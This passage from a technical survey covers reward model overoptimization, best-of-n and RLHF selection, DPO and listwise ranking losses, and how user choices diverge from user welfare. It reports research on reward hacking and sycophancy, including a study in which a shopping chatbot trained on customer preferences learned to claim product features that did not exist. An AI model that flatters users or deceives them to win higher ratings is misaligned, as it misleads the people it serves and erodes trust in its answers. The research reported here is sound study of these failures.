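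Earlier papers commonly gave the KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the original policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper limit. For $n = 4$ the limit is 0.64, while the true value in our example is 0.56. The difference can be much larger if a model can write only two responses, each half the time, because the divergence then never exceeds 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice.

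Like a ranker, best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is a response the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in a thousand is a fifth reply, E, which flatters the user and gets the facts wrong, and the rest are divided equally among A, B, C and D. The reward model mistakenly gives E the highest score.

| Method | Share of E if its reward is 4 | Share of E if its reward is 8 |
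|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Best policy under RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 2.7% | 60% |

A ranker can't make this mistake unless E is among its candidates. For best-of-$n$, the danger depends on the number of samples, and for RLHF it depends on how badly the reward model overrates E. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

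### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when training or selection pushes a learned score so far that true quality suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiments on it at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 family, and reported them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for them. The researchers used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher score as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used the proxies for best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning and checked the results with the gold model.

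The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Gao and his colleagues chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The second formula can't hold for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

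Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so quality fell more slowly. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

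Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so it isn't a good measure for comparing the two methods. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, a gain of one point in the proxy's score then brings a gain in quality of

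$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This fraction is less than 1, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but the fraction is always positive, so quality never falls. The researchers think the decline happens mainly because the policy moves toward text unlike the text in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

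The gold model defines quality in the experiments, so they don't measure the difference between what judges choose and what people want. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the second formula also fits the curves from direct alignment, which uses no separate reward model.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

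Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The derivation assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A divergence of $K$ then allows an average gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, choosing the best of four samples with a perfect judge gives a divergence of 0.64 and an average gain of 1.03 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 1.13. The amount of data imposes a second limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds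 the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

Under this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. A developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and his colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth with $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes $\log M$ from its square root. The square root's advantage was clearer with the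 larger proxies. The study confirms that returns diminish quickly, but a model judged the responses, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

Khalaf and colleagues study when to stop increasing $n$. They prove that, for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or reverses exactly once. They describe overoptimization as inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising. A single turning point makes the best $n$ easier to find, given some responses with both proxy and true scores. They also recommend a softer version of best-of-$n$, which picks each sample with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$ instead of always taking the top one. This limits the damage from an overrated sample, but the choice then depends again on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

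*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score itself by subtracting a penalty for responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising.

### How each system shapes its next data

A ranker's log contains choices only from slates that the ranker composed. When the ranker overrates a candidate, it shows that candidate near the top, and the mistake gradually becomes visible in the log as people pass the candidate over. Underrating a candidate is a mistake that can last, because few people see the candidate.

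One remedy is to add some randomness to the order, for instance by drawing each ranking from a Plackett-Luce model. With our four scores, C would come first half the time and D 12.5% of the time. If all the scores doubled, D would come first 4.5% of the time. The RLHF policy gives the same figures because it uses the same formula. A ranker that explores this way therefore also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores.

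Like shuffling, exploration shows some users worse results, and a new ranker trained on too few clicks can be much worse than the old one. *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) limits how far each update can move a document. The method compares the document's weight in the ranking metric under the new and old rankers and stops rewarding the new ranker once the ratio passes a cap. With nDCG weights and a cap of 1.15, moving a relevant document from fourth place to third already passes the cap. The idea comes from PPO, a common algorithm in RLHF.

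Gupta and colleagues simulated users who mostly clicked on irrelevant documents. Every method they tested made the ranking worse. The damage leveled off under the cap but kept growing with an earlier safety method as clicks accumulated. The cap can loosen as more data comes in, but until then it slows the discovery of good documents that the old ranker had placed far down the page.

In RLHF, people usually compare responses from an early version of the policy, and training then moves the policy away from those responses. If the reward model overrates a new response, the error doesn't get corrected as it might in a search log, because in the basic method nobody judges the new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not lead to the best policy. It proposes retraining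 the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write. This resembles inverse propensity weighting for clicks and has a similar weakness, since weighting can't help if the old data contain nothing like the new responses.

The more direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the usual solution and notes that timing matters. Collecting labels too often wastes information, while waiting too long lets the policy reach text that the reward model can't judge. Gao and his colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

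$$b\,d \log k.$$

Four rounds would therefore bring twice the benefit of two, and doubling the benefit again would take 16 rounds. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern from later experiments, in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization but each round helped less than the one before.

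New comparisons also become less informative as the policy narrows. If the policy writes C 73% of the time, two samples for the same request will both be C 53% of the time. About one pair in 240 will compare A with D, down from one in eight under the starting policy.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested whether fresh responses are always better. They used direct preference optimization, a direct alignment method, and had an automated judge label all the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

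| Model | Before training | After training on existing responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, second round | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr did better with existing responses at first, and with its own once it had improved. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. A weak model's own responses may be neither, so it makes sense to start with comparisons of other models' responses.

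### Reinforcement learning for rankers

These differences don't come from reinforcement learning, because a ranker can use it too. The action is then a whole ranking, and the reward is the ranking's usefulness:

$$U = \sum_k \theta_k\, \rho(y_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ and $\rho$ are the examination probabilities and relevances of the click model. In our click example, the order A, B, C, D has a value of 0.31 and the best order, C, B, A, D, has a value of 0.54. These are the expected numbers of clicks per showing.

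In *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) train a Plackett-Luce ranker with policy gradients. The simplest policy gradient credits every placement with the reward for the whole ranking, so documents below a highly relevant first result also get credit for it. Their method instead estimates each document's exposure, the average attention it receives, and calculates the loss from that. Developers can then train for other goals, such as dividing attention fairly among documents, with a few extra lines of code.

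The tests used two sets of search queries with experts' relevance labels. On MSLR-Web30k, with 1,000 sampled rankings per training step, the new method reached an nDCG of 0.481 over the top ten results, compared with 0.479 for the best alternative. On Istella-S, the new method and most of the alternatives scored about 0.746. The new method's main advantage was that it learned faster. Subtracting a baseline, as in RLHF, improved nearly every method and mattered much more than which method was used.

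Each MSLR-Web30k query came with about 125 preselected documents, which gave a ranker more than $10^{20}$ different top tens to choose from. Even so, a person could read all 125 documents and check their scores, but nobody could do this for every response a language model might write.

With a large catalog, a ranker's task is closer to a language model's. Choosing the top listing from a million is like taking the best of a million samples, so the winner is likely to be one whose score is too high. *Towards Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Policies with Human Feedback* (Xiao and Wang, 2022) reports a related problem in a recommender trained on old logs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The recommender ranked items very badly, partly because it gave unrealistic values to items that the logs didn't cover.

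Their own method multiplies the recommender's current probabilities by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and then trains the recommender toward the result. Here $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF. The method also learns the relative order of items instead of their absolute values, since a recommender needs only the order.

### Answers that no candidate contains

A ranker only orders the replies it is given, which protects it from unfamiliar text but also limits how much it can help. If all four replies are wrong, even the best possible ranker must put a wrong one first. The scores may not show that all four are wrong, because they only measure how the replies compare with one another.

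Generating more candidates helps if the language model sometimes writes the right answer. Suppose it writes the right answer 1% of the time and the reward model always scores that answer highest. The best of four samples will be right 4% of the time, and the best of 100 will be right 63% of the time, but the model must then write 100 responses to every request. RLHF does most of that extra computation once, during training. If the right answer's reward is 6 points higher than that of every other response and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes it 80% of the time on the first try.

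RLHF makes the rare correct answer common in the same way that it made the flattering reply E common, and which of the two it promotes depends only on the accuracy of the reward. Even a perfect reward can't help if the starting policy never writes the correct answer, because $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a probability of zero stays zero.

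## Training a language model directly on ranked choices

We can invert the formula for the best policy under RLHF to work out the rewards from the starting policy and the best policy, up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to train a language model on comparisons with an ordinary ranking loss. The method, DPO, needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

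### Rewards as ratios of probabilities

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the last term cancels. DPO therefore gives each response an implicit reward,

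$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training. If a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l))}\big).$$

This is RankNet's pairwise loss with scores computed from the language model. If the starting policy writes each of our four replies 25% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, a policy that writes A 12.5% of the time, B 25%, C 50% and D 12.5% has implicit rewards of −0.69, 0, 0.69 and −0.69. Each reward is 0.69 lower than the logarithm of the reply's appeal weight, because $\log Z(x)$ is 0.69. The differences between rewards are still correct, so C still has an 80% chance of beating A.

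As in RankNet, the size of each training step is proportional to the probability of the wrong result, as computed from the scores. At the start every implicit reward is 0, so all comparisons count equally. Later, training concentrates on the pairs that the language model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On a task where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimal policy, so this result suggests that PPO had not reached it.

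### One winner, then several places

The same substitution works for a selection from a larger slate. Multinomial logit also depends only on differences between scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels again:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\hat r(x, y_j)}}, \qquad \ell = -\log P(b \mid S),$$

where $b$ is the winner. This is the softmax loss with implicit rewards as the scores. With two candidates, the formula reduces to DPO.

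For a top-$k$ ranking, we remove each winner from the slate and repeat:

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\hat r(x, y_j)}},$$

with the top $k$ numbered in order and the rest in any order. The picks need an order, however. If a shopper likes five products equally, the Plackett-Luce probability of that set is a sum over all 120 orders in which the five could fill the top places, and for ten products there are 3.6 million orders. *Mult-DPO* (2026), which deals with recommender systems, calls this direct extension infeasible even for moderate $k$.

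### Ranking losses for language models

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, an early method for longer rankings. PRO uses the Plackett-Luce loss but scores a response by its average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. This score doesn't involve the starting policy, so PRO adds an ordinary supervised loss on the best response to keep the writing fluent. Without this supervised loss, the overlap between the model's wording and the reference answers fell by more than half.

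"Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment" compares its method, PRO, with DPO by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF. A reward model that was not used in training scored the answers from 0 to 100. With two responses per training prompt, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. Adding a third response from Alpaca, a fairly weak model, put DPO slightly ahead, 59.3 to 58.7. When the third response came from ChatGPT, PRO led 68.0 to 64.1.

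Most of that benefit came from knowing which response was best. When Song and colleagues kept only the first term of the ranking loss, which compares the best response with the rest, the scores with three responses fell by 0.6 and 0.2 points. Human judges rated PRO less favorably than GPT-4 did. Comparing PRO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, GPT-4 chose PRO's 55% of the time and the dataset's 41%. People called 56% of the comparisons ties and split the rest almost evenly.

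Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, generalized the idea by putting DPO's implicit rewards into any loss from learning to rank. Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, weights each pair as LambdaRank does:

$$\ell = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \left|\frac{1}{\log(1 + k_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1 + k_j)}\right| \log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)}\big).$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $k_i$ is the response's position when we sort the slate by implicit reward. The Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order of the labels, so it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ gives the pair with the two highest labels almost 60 times as much weight in the first case, if the positions are the same.

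The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt from a small T5 language model. A larger model then compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning, which is the same as its Borda count. The table shows how often another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained policy's output to the reference text.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 49.3% | 25.7% |
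| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

LiPO-λ's lead on summaries is within the margin of error, but human raters also favored it. They chose its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for the Plackett-Luce version. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. LiPO-λ also came first when Liu and colleagues trained on people's own rankings of three responses. But that test had only 155 prompts, and LiPO-λ led DPO by just two or three.

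The softmax loss did badly here because of the labels. A response that beats all seven rivals gets a label of 0.94, but the eight labels add up to 4, so its target share is 23%. If the data instead recorded that response as the one selected, its target would be 100%. Liu and colleagues note that the softmax loss works best with sparse labels such as clicks.

*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to that kind of data. The prompt lists a user's past items and some candidates, and the response is the title of the item the user chose next. The loss is the one-winner formula above, with several randomly sampled items as the losers. It gives the most weight to the losers that the policy currently rates highest. The paper reports better recommendations than earlier methods on three datasets. However, the user may not have seen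 the randomly sampled items, so the method can make the option-set error described earlier.

Later papers changed the training target. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) trains the policy to maximize NDCG itself. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues start with separate preference shares for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, mix them with randomly drawn weights, and fit the policy to the mixture. They suggest that users could later change the weights without retraining. However, the policy in their formula doesn't take the weights as an input, and the loss is linear in them, so training on random weights has the same minimum as training on their average.

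### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng developed Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), a framework published at the ICLR conference in 2026. It works with any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the candidates' scores and have a usable gradient. They compared multinomial logit with the rank-based Mallows model.

Under the Mallows model, the probability of a selection falls by a factor of $\phi$ for every candidate that ranks above the winner. The negative logarithm is therefore $-\log\phi$ times the number of such candidates, plus a constant. This count changes in jumps, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a smooth curve:

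$$\ell = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_i - \hat r_b)}}.$$

For the top-two ranking "C, then B" from our slate, the loss becomes

$$\ell = -\log \phi(x)\,\big[\,3\,s(\hat r_B - \hat r_C) + s(\hat r_A - \hat r_B) + s(\hat r_D - \hat r_B)\,\big],$$

where $s$ is the same curve. The 3 reflects the greater cost of a mistake at the top.

Smoothing makes the loss depend on the sizes of the gaps again, but differently from DPO. If the policy scores the winner 4 points below a rival, DPO pushes the two apart with a weight of 0.98. The Mallows loss has a weight of only 0.02 times $-\log\phi$, because its curve is nearly flat at a gap that large. A mislabeled comparison therefore affects the policy less, but the policy also corrects its own serious mistakes more slowly.

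The method also needs a value of $\phi$ for each prompt. Tang and Feng estimate it from how well the language model predicts the words of the responses, and prompts with more predictable responses get more weight. Predictable wording is only a rough sign that people would agree on which response is best.

The researchers used about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each one, the model they were about to train wrote five responses, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored and ranked them. Pairwise methods used only the best and worst responses. Single-winner methods compared the best response with the other four, and top-two methods compared the best two, in order, with the other three. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

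GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' outputs against reference answers on three tests: 805 general questions from AlpacaEval 2, 500 technical problems from Arena-Hard and 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval also includes a win rate adjusted for length, since judges tend to favor long answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
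|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| SimPO | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, all pairs from top-two rankings | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Multinomial logit, single winner | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
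| Mallows, single winner | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 67.6% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

The Mallows top-two method beat DPO by 12.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate. Two-thirds of that gain came from changing the loss rather than from richer feedback, since it appeared when training on pairs alone. With multinomial logit, using four losing responses instead of one raised the win rate by 8 points, but knowing the runner-up added nothing.

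Controlling for length cut the Mallows method's lead over DPO to 0.7 points, which suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer answers. SimPO, a pairwise method that averages log-probability over the response's length, had the highest length-controlled score. The Arena-Hard result also depended on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the Mallows top-two method scored 25.8% and DPO 25.9%.

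Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows top-two method beat DPO on the raw AlpacaEval score, 59.8% to 56.1%, but scored lower with length control, 55.6% to 58.0%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it beat DPO on both the raw score, 37.6% to 19.9%, and the length-controlled score, 29.6% to 23.3%.

Splitting the rankings into pairs made DPO worse and raised its training time from 1.5 hours to 11.5, while the ranked-choice methods took 3.5. But Liu and colleagues found that using all the pairs helped. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues calculated the loss over a prompt's whole list at once, whereas training on separate pairs can make a model overfit, as it did in the InstructGPT work. They may also differ because Tang and Feng's ordinary DPO already used the clearest pair available, the best response against the worst. Tang and Feng's experiment doesn't separate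 these explanations.

With five responses, the Mallows method's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.2% for a single winner to 53.0% for the top two, then fell to 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full ranking. These differences are small relative to the standard error of 1.7 points, so the best ranking length remains uncertain. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places in a ranking are harder to tell apart and add noise.

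A reward model made all the choices in this study, and language models judged the results. The study therefore compares the losses, but doesn't show how well models trained with them would learn from the choices of people, who skip responses, favor those at the top of the screen and get tired.

### Noisy rankings and larger slates

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, start from the possibility that a recorded ranking is wrong. Their loss mixes the recorded ranking $\mu$ with the worst possible one:

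$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = (1 - \rho)\,\ell(\mu) + \rho \max_{\mu'} \ell(\mu'),$$

where $\ell$ is the Plackett-Luce loss and $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. Finding the worst ranking takes only a sort. Every ranking has the same product of weights in its numerator, so the least likely one has the largest denominators. Those are the sums of the weights still on the slate, and they stay largest if the smallest weights leave first. The worst ranking of our slate is therefore A, D, B, C, or the same with A and D swapped. The more the policy separates the responses, the larger this second term grows, so it discourages overconfidence.

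Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each and corrupted some of the training rankings. They measured agreement with clean rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with $\rho = 0.05$.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
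|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbors swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| A lower response moved to first place in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss helped most when the errors were at the top, but it slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.10 lowered the last figure to 0.076, which is worse than the ordinary loss achieved, so developers have to tune $\rho$.

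In a second experiment, the policy generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust term, ranking four responses instead of two didn't help. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 25.0% of the time with two responses and 23.8% with four. With the robust term, the figures were 27.7% and 28.9%.

In theory, larger slates should help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback, including one from Thekumparampil and colleagues, failed to improve with longer feedback and could even get worse. They study a learner that chooses which options to show in each of $T$ rounds and receives a Plackett-Luce ranking of them. Their algorithm picks the set of options with the highest average uncertainty. If every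 set has $K$ options and $d$ is the number of features, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Showing four options instead of two would therefore halve the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case, which leaves room for faster improvement. The result assumes that people rank eight options according to the same model as two. If their judgments get less reliable as the slate grows, the advantage could disappear.

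### What direct training gives up

RLHF produces a policy and a reward model, while DPO produces only a policy. Developers can reuse the reward model to choose the best of several samples, filter another model's responses or train a new policy. A DPO policy contains an implicit reward, but calculating it for a new candidate means running both the trained and the starting model over the whole text. The implicit reward also provides little information about text that neither model would write. To compare DPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, Rafailov and colleagues had to train a separate reward model.

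Direct training often still uses a reward model, but at an earlier stage, to label the responses. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Tang and Feng, and Song and colleagues did it for their longer rankings. Developers who do this skip the reinforcement learning stage but still need to build a reward model, and the policy can inherit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct training on a fixed dataset also doesn't evaluate the policy's current outputs. Suppose a policy writes A 5% of the time, B 10%, C 20% and D 5%, and the other 60% of the time it writes text that nobody has compared. The ratios among the four replies are the same as in the earlier example, so the loss is the same, however bad the new text is. In RLHF, the reward model would score that text, though perhaps wrongly. Fresh comparisons reduce the problem, as they do in RLHF, but people or a reward model must make them.

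PPO can also train on unlabeled prompts, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Basic DPO can't use such prompts. DPO still did better than PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' one test on unfamiliar material, in which models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence and left open whether DPO policies could label new prompts for themselves.

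## When users' choices depart from their interests

Suppose people ask our assistant whether to apologize to a friend after a quarrel. Reply C tells them they did nothing wrong, and reply B suggests apologizing. Half the people who ask pick C and a quarter pick B, so a well-fitted model gives C the highest score. If an apology would have saved the friendship, the ranker puts the worse reply first, even though the model fits people's choices accurately.

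The argument for learning from choices has three steps:

1. People choose what serves them.
2. The log records what they chose.
3. A ranker or policy that follows a good model of those choices therefore serves people.

The second premise can fail because people overlook options or leave no feedback. The conclusion can fail because pooled scores favor some people over others, or because training over-optimizes a score. Even if all these problems were solved, choice data alone could not test the first premise.

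### Habit, impulse, flattery and hidden errors

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest may empty the bowl out of habit or impulse while hoping that the host won't refill it. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment and refills it makes matters worse, though refilling it might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

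The guest knows that the chips were a mistake, but flattery is harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a conflict in which most people online had judged the main character to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either sided with the character or didn't. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

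| Effect of the flattering AI | Written conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. The experiments measured intentions rather than later behavior, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Still, people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

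People also make errors that they cannot detect at the time they choose. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that met the customer's requirement was worth up to 1 point, depending on its price. Buying nothing was worth 0, and an unsuitable purchase was worth −1.

If the customer needs an 8K television and none of the three is 8K, the honest reply leads to no purchase and a value of 0. A false reply might leave the customer 90% sure that the cheapest set is suitable, so the purchase appears to be worth

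$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

If a customer compares the replies right away, they prefer the false one, though its true value is −1. In the experiment, a larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. As the chatbot trained on these choices, satisfaction rose and the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

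Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 rated interactions with the chatbot Claude, using a language model to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These interactions, and those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was lower when there were signs, often including regret, that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. This suggests that ratings fall when people notice a harm rather than when it occurs. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

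### When engagement rises and welfare falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan turn the chips example into a model of someone viewing posts or videos one at a time. The person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model defines welfare by what the reflective side wants. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability $q$. While interested, it gains an average of $v$ per item. Every item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ if spent elsewhere.

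With probability $p$, an item captures the impulsive side, and the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective side remains interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. The impulsive side then keeps the person there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which bring only costs. If the person visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected welfare $S$ are

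$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective side decides not to visit, and both values are 0. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
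| Harder still to stop viewing | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

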